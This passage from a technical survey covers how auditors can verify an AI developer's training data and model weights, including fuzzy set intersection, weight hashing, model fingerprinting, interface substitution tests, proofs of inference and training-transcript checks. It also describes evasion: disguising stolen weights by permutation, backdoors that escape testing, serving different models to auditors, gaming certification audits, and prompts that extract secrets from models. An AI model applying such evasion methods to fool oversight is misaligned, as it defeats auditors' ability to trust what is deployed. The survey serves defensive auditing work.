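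Adir and colleagues use band keys to avoid comparing every pair. Each party computes the keys for all its records and enters them into an ordinary PSI protocol. Two records that share a key count as similar. The protocol hides the keys themselves, so neither party can keep the other's and test guesses against them later. Comparing about a million (2²⁰) records on each side took between 11 and 45 minutes, depending on the network. The fastest exact PSI takes about a second for lists of that length. Their method is slower partly because they chose a simple Diffie-Hellman protocol and partly because each record has many keys.

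This design also assumes semi-honest parties, and its false matches harm privacy as well as accuracy. In exact PSI, the parties learn only about items they both hold, but a fuzzy match may tell one party that the other holds a record the first has never seen. Adir and colleagues give the example of a match between "David Doe" and "Davy Don", who may be different people. A looser threshold therefore leaks more, and the parties may not find out how much, because they often cannot count false matches without showing each other the records.

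Similarity scores are riskier than exact matches. *PrivMin* (2017) points out that a party with enough background knowledge can use a score to work out whether the other party's set contains a particular element. For example, an auditor who knew most of a confidential report could try several versions of a missing sentence and see which one raised the score. An exact match would not reveal which guess was closer, because a guess with one wrong word gets the same answer as one that is entirely wrong. The paper proposes adding random noise to the MinHash values to achieve differential privacy. Answering only yes or no and limiting the number of runs would also help.

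### Pictures and distances

Pictures have no words to cut into shingles, so the parties need a different fingerprint. A perceptual hash is a short string that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. A simple version shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the rest. Two pictures match if their 64-bit strings differ in no more than an agreed number of places. The photographer's picture might still match after a slight crop, but a heavy crop or a mirror image would change many bits.

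The threshold involves the same trade-off as before. If the hashes of unrelated pictures were random, two of them would differ in five places or fewer about once in two trillion pairs. Comparing 1,000 pictures with a billion would then produce at least one false match a little over a third of the time. Allowing up to ten differences would produce around 10,000. Real pictures are less varied than random strings, so the true numbers would be higher.

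Fuzzy PSI finds items that are close together without revealing the rest. In the version by Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF*, each item is a point with d coordinates, and two points match if the distance between them is at most δ. The protocol has two stages:

1. The parties jointly give every point an identifier. Any two points within δ of each other get the same one, but so may some that are further apart.
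2. For points with the same identifier, the parties check the distance. In the simplest case, every coordinate must be within δ. One party encodes the acceptable range for each of its coordinates, and the other looks up its own coordinate. Each receives a share that looks random, and the two shares cancel if the coordinate is in range. The parties add up their shares and run a private equality test on the totals.

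Only the party receiving the result learns which of the other party's points matched. Because of the first stage, the parties don't have to compare every pair.

With 65,536 (2¹⁶) points on each side, 16 coordinates per point and a threshold of 32, the protocol took about 50 seconds and sent 5.5 gigabytes over a simulated connection of 10 gigabits a second. An earlier protocol took more than 52 minutes on the same machine and sent 48 gigabytes. The new protocol still sends over 2,000 times as much data per item as the fastest exact PSI. At 10 megabits a second, its data transfer alone would take over an hour.

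The protocol also assumes that each party's own points are well separated, meaning that every point differs clearly from all the others in at least one coordinate. A training collection such as RealNews, where more than one article in eight is a near-duplicate, would probably violate this assumption unless the developer removed the near-duplicates first. The researchers leave open what happens to accuracy when the assumption fails. *Efficient Fuzzy PSI under One-Sided Assumptions* (August 2026) covers the case where only one party's set has to meet such a condition, which would suit an auditor with a short, varied list.

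Yang, Hao and colleagues prove security only against semi-honest parties. They say it is unclear how to protect against malicious ones without losing much of the speed, because the parties would need an efficient way to check that the encoded ranges are well formed.

### Paraphrase, translation and synthetic rewriting

All the methods described so far depend on surface resemblance. A translation of d5 into French would share almost no shingles with the original, and a thorough paraphrase would share few. Bore and colleagues treat whether two texts mean the same thing as a separate problem from the one their system solves. Researchers have found that reworded or translated test questions can pass overlap checks and still raise a model's scores.

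Developers also routinely rewrite data before training on it, using language models to turn messy web pages into clean explanations or into questions and answers. The developer's inventory may then list millions of synthetic documents that match nothing on the auditor's list, although each is based on an article someone wrote. Rewriting also makes it less clear what should count as a match. Most people would call a close paraphrase a copy, but they may disagree about a summary or a set of exam questions drawn from a textbook chapter.

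The parties could convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They could then use fuzzy PSI to find embeddings that are close together. Embeddings commonly have hundreds of coordinates, while the largest test above used 16. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of coordinates, 768 coordinates would require around 260 gigabytes for the same 65,536 items. Texts on the same subject also tend to have similar embeddings, so two journalists' separate reports of one election could match.

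A language model can also read both sides' documents inside a trusted execution environment. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a prototype that uses an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 chip. Each party sends encrypted documents, which are decrypted only inside the environment. A model with seven to nine billion parameters answers an agreed question about them, and a second model checks the answer for sensitive details and rewrites it if necessary. The hardware signs hashes of the weights, the inputs and the output. An auditor could compare the signed input hash with the developer's earlier commitment to confirm that the developer entered the list it had committed to.

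The test closest to list matching used 250 Wikipedia abstracts in 14 categories. Each party had a set of abstracts, and the model had to name the categories that appeared in every set. Its F1 score was between 0.64 and 0.69 with the protections on and between 0.68 and 0.78 without them. F1 counts both missed and false answers, and a perfect score is 1. These results show that a small model can find common subjects fairly well, but not that it can tell whether one document is a rewritten copy of another. Duddu and He mention matching records by meaning as a possible use but did not test it.

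The design includes a second model because the hardware cannot stop the first from revealing secrets in its answer. In this test, hostile prompts made the unprotected models reveal sensitive details in 49% to 100% of answers. The protections reduced this to 4% or less. The true rate may be higher, since the researchers counted only details that an automatic tool had marked as sensitive. All parties must also trust the chip makers, and the design does not cover side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing or power use.

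Speed is another obstacle. In another test, the model read every record in a private database in a fixed order, so that the server could not tell which ones were relevant to a query. Each record took between 1.9 and 3.2 seconds, and Duddu and He consider the method impractical for more than 100,000 records. At 1.9 seconds per document, one machine would need about 60 years to read a billion documents. A developer could use embeddings to choose which documents the model reads, but the check would then miss any copy that the embeddings did not pick out.

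Recording the source of each rewritten document may be a better defence than cleverer matching. The G7 guidance on AI inventories already has a field for naming the dataset that another is largely derived from. A developer could apply the same idea to individual documents by committing to its raw data before processing and linking every rewritten document to the hash of its source. The auditor would then compare its own list with the sources, where ordinary exact and near-duplicate matching still work. The auditor could also pick some rewritten documents at random and have a model in a protected environment judge whether they plausibly came from the stated sources. These records would help most with developers that rewrite text for ordinary reasons, since a dishonest developer could leave an embarrassing source out of the raw data it commits to.

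To detect test questions hidden in the training data, the auditor can also compare the model's scores on the original test and a newly written one, as researchers did with GSM8k. This works even if the model was trained on translated or reworded versions, because it relies on the model's performance rather than on similarity between texts.

### Manufactured matches

Some parties may want a false match. A developer required to train on certain safety data could try to appear to hold it, and someone with a grievance against a developer could try to make an innocent dataset appear to contain a forbidden work. Exact hashes resist this, but similarity fingerprints are weaker because they are designed to give similar values to different files. Researchers have produced unrelated pictures with matching perceptual hashes.

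The parties can make this harder by choosing the MinHash functions at random after both have committed to their lists, so that neither can tailor its documents to the functions. But the developer then has to compute new values for the whole collection and cannot reuse an index such as PUFFER's. A compromise that takes less computation is to use the existing index to find candidates and then test only those with fresh functions.

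Fresh functions do not help if a party can enter band keys that were not computed from any document. To prevent this, each party would have to prove that it computed its keys from the documents it committed to, or compute them on hardware that both sides trust.

The surest defence is to examine the documents behind a match before acting on it. The developer can open its commitment to the matching document, either to the auditor or to a reviewer bound to secrecy, and keep the rest of its list closed. This would quickly expose a meaningless file that happened to have a matching fingerprint. It would also settle most cases like the flight advertisements, where the match is genuine but nobody copied anything that matters. Review can't catch missed matches, because there is no pair to examine. An auditor who can review matches easily should therefore use a looser threshold, as far as the extra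 leakage allows.

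## Checking that two sets of weights are the same model

Near-duplicate matching works on text because a copied article usually keeps most of its phrases. Weights have no equivalent of phrases to compare. Rounding a weight file changes almost every number in it but barely affects the model, while changing a few well-chosen numbers can reverse the model's answers. The simplest test is whether the two sets of weights are exactly equal.

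### Hashing the weights

A weight file holds a model's tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as the weights of one layer. A hash of the whole file changes if any weight changes, but also if someone edits a date in the file's header. To avoid false alarms of this kind, each party can put its weights in a canonical form before hashing them:

1. Agree on a name for each tensor and list the tensors alphabetically.
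2. Write every number in the same format, and the numbers within each tensor in the same order.
3. Hash each tensor together with its name and dimensions.
4. Combine the hashes in a Merkle tree.

Equal roots mean the parties have the same numbers in the same places. If the roots differ, the parties can compare the hashes of individual tensors to see which changed. Like signing, the check takes little longer than reading the files.

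The developer's 32-bit file W and the auditor's 16-bit copy W′ from the earlier example fail this check, because rounding changed one weight from 0.1234567 to 0.1234741. The developer can instead round W to 16 bits and hash the result. If the hash matches that of W′, then W′ is a rounded copy of W, or of a file so close to W that it rounds to the same numbers. The parties have to specify the exact 16-bit format, because another one, bfloat16, rounds the same weight to 0.1235352. Rounding to four bits is harder to reproduce, because programs that do this often use sample data to choose the rounded values, so the parties would need the same program and samples.

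Honest parties' hashes can also differ for other reasons.

| Cause | What differs | How to compare the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Nearly every number | Round the more precise copy, then hash |
| Sharding (splitting a model across files) | The number and contents of the files | Rejoin any split tensors and hash tensors, not files |
| File format | Headers, tensor names, order of the bytes | Convert both copies to the canonical form |
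| Merged adapter | The tensors that the adapter modifies | Hash the original weights and the adapter separately |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies an existing model. If a layer has the weight matrix M, the adapter supplies two thin matrices, B and A, and the modified layer uses M + BA. One party may store the three matrices separately while another stores only the sum. Merging the separate matrices may not reproduce the other party's file exactly, because computers round after each addition and (a + b) + c can therefore differ slightly from a + (b + c).

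Nobody can guess the weights of a secret model, so a plain hash of them reveals much less than a plain hash of a document. But a developer that built on an open model may have left some tensors unchanged, and anyone could recognise their hashes. To hide this, the developer can use salted commitments or the private equality test described earlier.

Hashing protects against false matches, but changing a single bit of the weights is enough to cause a false mismatch. It therefore suits a developer that has to show its model hasn't changed, but doesn't help an auditor who suspects that a developer copied someone else's model and disguised it.

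### Different numbers, same function

Suppose a small network takes a number x, passes it through two hidden units and adds up the results:

f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x) + 5 · max(0, −4x).

ReLU, or max(0, z), replaces negative numbers with zero. The weight file contains incoming weights 2 and −4 and outgoing weights 3 and 5. The table shows two ways to change the file without changing the function.

| Version | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | f(1) | f(−1) |
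|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −4 | 3, 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Units swapped | −4, 2 | 5, 3 | 6 | 20 |
| First unit rescaled | 4, −4 | 1.5, 5 | 6 | 20 |

Swapping the units only changes the order in which the network adds the same two terms. Rescaling leaves the output unchanged because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z) for any positive c, so doubling a unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight cancel out. The three versions give the same output for every input, but their hashes are unrelated.

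The hidden units in a layer of 4,096 can be arranged in 4,096! orders, a number with about 13,000 digits. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why reordering them doesn't change a language model's output. A feed-forward layer, one of the two main kinds of layer in these models, computes σ(ZW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where Z is the input and σ acts on each number separately. If P is a matrix that reorders the hidden units, replacing W₁ with W₁P, b₁ with b₁P and W₂ with P⁻¹W₂ gives the same output, because σ is the same for every unit and P then cancels with P⁻¹. Attention layers, which combine information from different words, allow similar changes. None of this requires training, so a thief could disguise a stolen model with very little computation.

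A stricter canonical form can undo some of these changes. The parties divide each hidden unit's incoming weights by their overall size, multiply its outgoing weights by the same amount, and then sort the units by an agreed rule. In the example, all three versions end up with incoming weights −1 and 1 and outgoing weights 20 and 6. In a real file, the division introduces small rounding errors, which would change the hash. If two units have almost the same value under the sorting rule, rounding may also swap them.

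Attention layers are harder to standardise. They multiply by two matrices in a row, W_V and W_O, and someone can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between them, so sorting is not enough. The parties can instead compare the product W_V W_O, which stays the same because (W_V P)(P⁻¹W_O) = W_V W_O. Tang and colleagues describe several methods that use such quantities. These methods produce a similarity score rather than a hash, and the score tolerates small rounding errors.

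### Similar numbers, different behaviour

Two models can have a high similarity score and still behave differently. One common score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and around 0 if they are unrelated. For example, a network with a million weights of equal size might answer yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum of its last ten hidden units. Reversing the signs of the ten weights in that sum reverses every answer, but the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is 0.99998.

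The same effect is weaker in real models. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the open model Llama-2-7b with Vicuna, a chat assistant made by training Llama-2-7b on another 370 million tokens. The two models' weights had a cosine similarity of 0.9985, although the training had turned a model that continues text into one that holds conversations.

The parties therefore need to say which of three claims they are testing.

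| Claim | Meaning | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Same file | Every number agrees in the canonical form | Checking that nobody changed the weights after an incident |
| Same function | The models give the same answers to every input | Checking a model that the developer converted or reorganised after testing |
| Same ancestry | One model derives from the other, or both derive from a third | Checking whether a developer left a base model off its inventory |

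Two copies of the same file have the same ancestry and, if the same software runs them, the same function. Models with the same function or ancestry can have different files. The rescaled network above has the same function as the original but a different file, and Vicuna shares its ancestry with Llama-2-7b but behaves differently.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

Zhang and colleagues point out that some developers claim to have trained their own models when they have modified someone else's. Comparing weights directly often fails to reveal this. After further training on 700 billion tokens, a descendant of Llama-2-7b had a cosine similarity of only 0.0098 with the original. Reordering the weights lowered the similarity to zero.

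Zhang and colleagues instead compare the models' activations, the numbers that pass between layers as a model processes text. The auditor gives both models the same 200 prompts and records the activations at one layer. This produces a matrix X for one model and Y for the other, each with one row per prompt. The auditor then computes K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which show how similarly each model represents every pair of prompts. The final score, called centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures how well K and L agree:

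CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

HSIC centres the two matrices, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, up to a constant that cancels. Reordering a model's units leaves the score unchanged, since (XP)(XP)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Descendants of Llama-2-7b scored 0.9973 on average at the chosen layer, while unrelated models scored 0.2223. The descendant trained on 700 billion more tokens scored 0.9962. Because the score stays high after so much training, it can reveal a common origin but cannot show that the file or its behaviour stayed the same.

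Tang and colleagues found that this method also gives high scores to unrelated models. They first tested it on random numbers, with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions. Two unrelated sets scored 0.976 because each sample resembled little except itself, so the diagonals dominated both matrices. A corrected formula lowered the score to 0.001, but seven real models, none derived from another, still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with it. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, which suggests that training on similar data leads models to represent text in similar ways.

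They then tested six fingerprinting methods on 14 source models and their relatives. They ran most methods on 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones, and counted a score of at least 0.5 as evidence of common ancestry.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights directly | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that survive reordering | 93.9% | 100% |
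| REEF | Activations at one layer | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Activations along directions linked to chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between paired prompts | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | Changes in activations from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

The threshold puts REEF at a disadvantage, since its scores averaged 0.889 for related pairs and 0.728 for unrelated ones. A higher threshold would wrongly flag fewer unrelated models but miss some related ones, because the two groups' scores overlap. For example, one Qwen base model scored 0.685 against an unrelated model and only 0.674 against its own chat version. Unrelated models scored much lower in Zhang and colleagues' tests, perhaps because those models were older and had been trained on less similar data.

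TrFP, Tang and colleagues' own method, records three numbers for each prompt and layer: how far the layer moves the activations relative to their size, how much this differs from the previous layer, and how far the activations have moved in total. All three are based on distances, which do not change when someone reorders the units. The fingerprint is less than 0.3 megabytes. The perfect result comes from the method's inventors, who tested only seven model families, so TrFP's error rate on other families could be higher.

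Other fingerprints depend on particular behaviour. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the pattern of activations associated with refusing harmful requests. This fingerprint survives rounding, fine-tuning and merging with other models, but weakens when someone removes the safety training. A safety auditor would probably especially want to trace such copies. *Stemma* (2026) needs only the model's answers. It sorts them into a fixed set of decisions and tests whether a suspect model has inherited the source's way of grouping inputs by decision.

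Most of these methods rely on thresholds chosen by experiment. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to replace them with statistical guarantees, which would help an auditor defend a disputed accusation.

A developer could keep its weights secret by computing the fingerprint itself and sending only the result, but it could then use a different model. To prevent this, the calculation could run in a trusted execution environment that first checks the hash of the weights against the developer's commitment. The auditor could encrypt its prompts and send them to the environment, so that the developer couldn't adjust the model to them.

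### Comparing answers through an interface

An auditor without access to the weights can send prompts to a model and study the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The auditor samples answers from a reference copy and from the public interface, then tests whether both sets come from the same distribution.

A developer can change Q without replacing the model. It may raise the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, or penalise repeated words, or add hidden instructions to every prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, relies on a difference between these changes and a substitution. New settings shift all the answers together, while a substitute that handles only some of the requests produces individual answers that look odd. The test has three steps:

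1. The auditor runs the claimed model on each answer and measures the surprise of every token, s = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. For a whole answer, the score is z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ², where H and σ² are the expected surprise and its variance at each token.
2. The auditor finds the one temperature at which the scores for the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the shift caused by honest settings.
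3. The auditor counts the answers that still have z above 3. If the count exceeds a threshold based on 16 to 19 honest configurations, the interface fails.

The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 interfaces that researchers had classed as honest. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows how often the test detected a developer that secretly sent 10% of requests for Qwen3.8-27B to another model.

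| Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, run by an outside company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run on the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows use the same substitute, so detection depends heavily on how someone runs the model. On the developer's platform, the test caught only 7% of cases with ordinary requests, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. Researchers also adjusted two older tests, including an adapted version of the one in Model Equality Testing, to tolerate the same honest settings. With short answers, neither test caught any of the cases where the substitute answered 10% of requests.

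*API-TAIL* requires the auditor to have the claimed model's weights, which rules it out for most closed models. *KBF* (2026) needs only an official interface to compare against, and it fingerprints a model by the limits of its knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in a test of 16 interfaces and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%.

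Some false alarms come from settings that a developer might change for good reasons. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged a different base model in 78% of trials and the same model at a slightly different temperature in 8%. But the test flagged the same model in 61% of trials when the amount of reasoning changed between its lowest and highest settings. An auditor who gets such a result should ask about settings before alleging that the developer swapped the model.

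No finite set of prompts can show that two models compute the same function. Suppose someone adds the term 1,000 · max(0, x − 100) to the two-unit network. The output stays the same for every input up to 100, but f(101) rises from 606 to 1,606. A backdoor works in a similar way, and an auditor who doesn't know its trigger is unlikely to find it.

The developer may also treat the auditor differently from other users. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions fairwashing, where a company serves a biased model to users and an unbiased one to auditors. Output tests are therefore more convincing if the auditor's requests come from ordinary accounts and look like ordinary traffic.

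### Replaying answers with the same random numbers

An auditor who has the weights can run a more sensitive test if the developer also discloses the seed, the starting value for its random number generator. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) covers models that choose the token i with the highest value of ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number that depends on the seed. An auditor who uses the same weights, settings and seed should get almost the same tokens as the developer.

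The match is not perfect, because different chips and software add numbers in different orders. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even with no random choice of tokens. In their own tests, the auditor and an honest developer agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Where they disagree, the auditor calculates how far the developer's token scores below the auditor's first choice, then averages this gap over many tokens. Disagreements with an honest developer tend to be near-ties, while a wrong model or setting produces larger gaps.

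The tests covered three models, with about a million tokens per configuration. The method distinguished a model rounded to four bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that a model's intermediate results were stored less precisely. On one model, it could not reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest runs came from a mix of chips, but it could when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the developer.

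The auditor needs far fewer tokens if the developer also saves a compressed record of the model's activations. The developer shortens the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix, and the auditor does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two results. This method detected four-bit rounding after two tokens. A match shows that the right model processed the text but not that the model wrote it, because a developer could write an answer by other means, run the real model over it and save those activations.

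Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the auditor can process all the tokens at once. The test suits cases where the model is open or the auditor has a copy of the weights. For a closed model, the developer could have a trusted machine on its premises run the replay and report only the score.

### Proving that an answer came from the committed weights

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets the auditor check that an answer came from a particular model without seeing the weights. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights. When the developer answers a prompt, it also proves that running the committed model on that prompt gives that answer. If an auditor tested the model behind the same commitment, users know that their answers came from the tested model.

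The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Wang (2026) estimates in *NanoZK* that a single proof for GPT-2 Small, which has only about 124 million weights, would involve more than a billion constraints, the equations the proof has to check. Wang instead proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of commitments, which reduces the memory needed. Karvonen and colleagues cite an older system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that a more recent system, FlashProve, takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to process the text in an efficient deployment.

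Longer texts may not add much to the proving time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that doubling the input to a model with 1.1 billion weights from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, because most of the work concerned the weights. The method saves time by proving a random sample of layers. Song says the prototype doesn't keep the model secret, so a developer with closed weights could not use it as it stands.

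Most of these systems also base the proof on a slightly different model from the one users get. Deployed models use floating-point numbers, but proofs are easier with integers, so the developer uses an integer version for the proof. Small differences between the two versions can add up over a long answer and change a token. An honest developer may then be unable to prove an answer it gave. *Seal, Then Sample* treats agreement between the two versions as something to measure and report separately from the proof.

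In Song's design, the developer commits to the weights in the number format it actually uses, along with hidden instructions and settings. It also commits to the intermediate results for each answer, and the proof checks a random sample of them, allowing for normal rounding. By default, an answer passes if errors account for less than half of the computation and less than half of the tokens break the rule for choosing them. Song argues that this is enough to catch common ways of saving money, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model.

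The number of checks depends on this tolerance. If half of the computation is wrong, each random check misses the problem with probability ½, and 105 checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A developer that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of passing. The system runs three such sets of checks, or 315 in total. Lowering the tolerance from a half to a tenth raises the total to 2,073 checks and requires about 6.6 times as much proving work.

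In a test with fewer checks, producing the proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Checking a proof of about eight megabytes takes around ten milliseconds on an ordinary processor. These are Song's own measurements. The mathematical argument that this faster version hides the weights is still incomplete.

Other designs save time by giving up some secrecy. Anchuri and colleagues have the developer commit to every activation in a Merkle tree. The auditor picks a random output unit and uses the committed weights to check its value against the units that feed into it. It then picks one of those units and does the same, continuing back to the input. Checking scattered units would work less well because errors tend to appear in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. The method reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds,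 but it reveals some activations and weights. Its security argument also covers only substitute models that behave substantially differently from the original.

*Sable* (2026) proves every bit of an answer from an integer model, but each proof also reveals part of the computation. A developer that used it for a closed model would gradually expose the weights. It therefore suits open models, whose weights aren't secret, when an auditor wants to check that a company is running the advertised model correctly.

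### Certified models that fail on fresh data

Even a perfect proof that the deployed model is the tested one does not show that the test was any good. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied schemes in which a developer commits to a model and proves that it meets a standard, such as 95% accuracy on the auditor's data. They produced models that scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The committed model never changed, and the commitments and proofs worked as intended.

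The weakness is that the developer could see the test data before committing to a model, and so prepare one that did well on those examples and badly on others. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that wants to reject valid claims but must first pass an accuracy audit. Knowing part of the test data was enough in some experiments, and common statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data did not reveal the manipulation. A proof of correct training would not help either, because the developer did train the model on the data it committed to.

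Most of the experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, though preliminary tests suggest that neural networks have the same weakness. Luck and colleagues also examined nine earlier certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable. Three of these six are vulnerable only if the auditor uses public test data, which the papers describing them allow.

The repair is to change the order of events:

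1. The developer commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a random sample of test data and sends it to the developer.
3. The developer proves that the committed model meets the standard on that sample.

The developer can't fit the model to the test, because the commitment fixes the model before anyone chooses the examples. The model's error rate on the test is therefore a fair estimate of its error rate on all data of the same kind. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is t, and the auditor passes any model whose error rate on the test is at most t + δ. With n independent examples, a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ passes with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, this is about 0.0007. If t is 5%, the auditor passes models with error rates of up to 7% on the test and can be confident that a model that passes has a true error rate of no more than 9%.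 Halving δ requires four times as many examples for the same bound.

The guarantee covers average performance on the kind of data the auditor samples, so the developer could still include a backdoor that affects one request in a million and hardly changes the average. The repair is also hard to apply to claims about how the developer trained the model, because the developer chooses the training data and the auditor cannot replace it with a random sample. For example, Luck and colleagues show that under a scheme that certifies differentially private training, copying some people's records many times weakens their privacy without invalidating the proof.

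The auditor also needs new examples for every audit, because the developer sees them in the second step. To reuse a hidden test set, the auditor could run the test in a trusted execution environment that receives the questions in encrypted form and releases only the final score.

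## Re-running training to link the data record to the weights

The developer's and auditor's inventories can match item for item even if the weights were trained on other data. The Merkle root and the hash make later changes to the data list and the weights detectable, but they don't show that the weights were trained on the listed data. To check that, the auditor needs evidence about the training run.

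*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* defines what this evidence must achieve. Suppose a developer trained weights W on a dataset D* and reports a dataset D. A proof of training data is a procedure with two properties:

- If the report is true (D = D*), the auditor accepts it with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- If the report is false (D ≠ D*), the auditor rejects it with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever fake evidence the developer can feasibly compute.

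Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below ½. An older idea, proof of learning, is meant to settle who owns a model, so it only has to stop fakes that take less computation than real training. A developer hiding illegal data might be willing to use more computation than real training takes. Choi and colleagues do not claim to have met their own definition. Any check that uses much less computation than the original training will almost certainly miss a report that is wrong about only a few documents, so they aim to catch larger lies with tests that work in experiments but lack a proof.

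### Checking a training transcript

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* explains why repeating the whole run and comparing the weights is unworkable: the developer would have to reveal its data and settings, the auditor would need as much computing as the developer, and differences between chips would keep the two sets of weights from matching exactly. Instead, the developer would keep a training transcript, made up of the training data in order, the settings (including random seeds) and checkpoints saved during the run, so that the auditor could test parts of the run.

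A transcript is useful only if the developer cannot write a second one that leads to the same weights. With no restrictions this is easy, because the developer could claim that its "random" starting weights happened to be the final ones. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the starting weights and the order of the data from the dataset itself. The developer computes a seed

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r),

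where r is a short random number that allows several experiments on the same data. Public generators turn s into the starting weights and the data order. Replacing one document changes s, which changes both completely, and the saved checkpoints no longer fit. The developer also can't design documents that push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when each document comes up. The auditor can recompute s from the documents' hashes alone.

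The checkpoints divide the run into segments. The auditor then makes four checks:

1. It recomputes the seed, the starting weights and the data order.
2. It measures how far the weights moved in each segment and looks for unusual jumps.
3. It samples documents from each segment and tests whether the model had memorised them at the right time.
4. It retrains suspicious segments, and perhaps some random ones, and compares the results with the reported checkpoints.

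The third check relies on models briefly overfitting to the data they have just been trained on. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the memorisation score is the model's average loss on documents held out of training minus its loss on d, where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the average loss is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.0, the score is 0.2. On average, the score is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, and then declines. If the scores for a segment's documents don't rise at that checkpoint, the developer probably didn't make the checkpoint by training on that segment.

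The auditor can also use these scores to put an upper limit on how much of a segment the developer skipped. The auditor measures how much each held-out document's score changed during the segment and finds the value that the lowest tenth of these changes fall below. If the developer skipped the whole segment, about a tenth of the segment's documents should also have changes below that value. If only 2% do, the developer skipped at most about 2%/10%, or 20%, of the segment's documents.

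### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of three Pythia models, the largest with a billion weights, whose makers had released the exact order of the training data. The memorisation effect appeared in both families and was clearer in larger models, but it weakened near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less. The table shows the test results for false transcripts of GPT-2's training.

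| False transcript | Memorisation test | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two different runs joined together | Memory of earlier segments stops abruptly at the join | The weights jump at the join |
| Checkpoints invented by averaging two real ones | Failed, using 1% of the data | Loss on held-out text can look normal |
| One segment with 50% extra web text, or 5% extra computer code | No visible difference | The weights move unusually far, and retraining gives different weights |
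| 5%, 50% or 95% of the data skipped | Consistently distinguished from honest training, using 1% of the data | Retraining can confirm it |

The memorisation test can't detect extra data because the auditor can't compute scores for undeclared documents it doesn't have. Only retraining can reveal them, and the auditor has to pick the right segment. If the developer added data throughout the run, retraining a few random segments should be enough. Adding a lot of data to one segment makes the weights change more, showing the auditor where to look, but a modest amount in a few segments escapes both random retraining and the check on weight changes. For this reason, Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. A developer might also hide extra training by secretly lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step.

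The tests take as little as 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, if the auditor samples 1% of the documents and running a model takes a third as much compute as training it. This excludes retraining, which would add about 5.6% for just one of 18 segments. The auditor also needs hardware that can reproduce the run. An auditor without enough hardware to retrain a whole segment could ask the developer to repeat it and save checkpoints closer together, then do the same within that segment until the pieces are small enough for the auditor to retrain.

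Confidentiality is a larger obstacle, since the auditor sees everything. Choi and colleagues suggest, but did not build, a system that gives the auditor only hashes and runs the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The developer would load the full data and weights there, and the auditor would confirm that they match the hashes.

### Why replay is inexact

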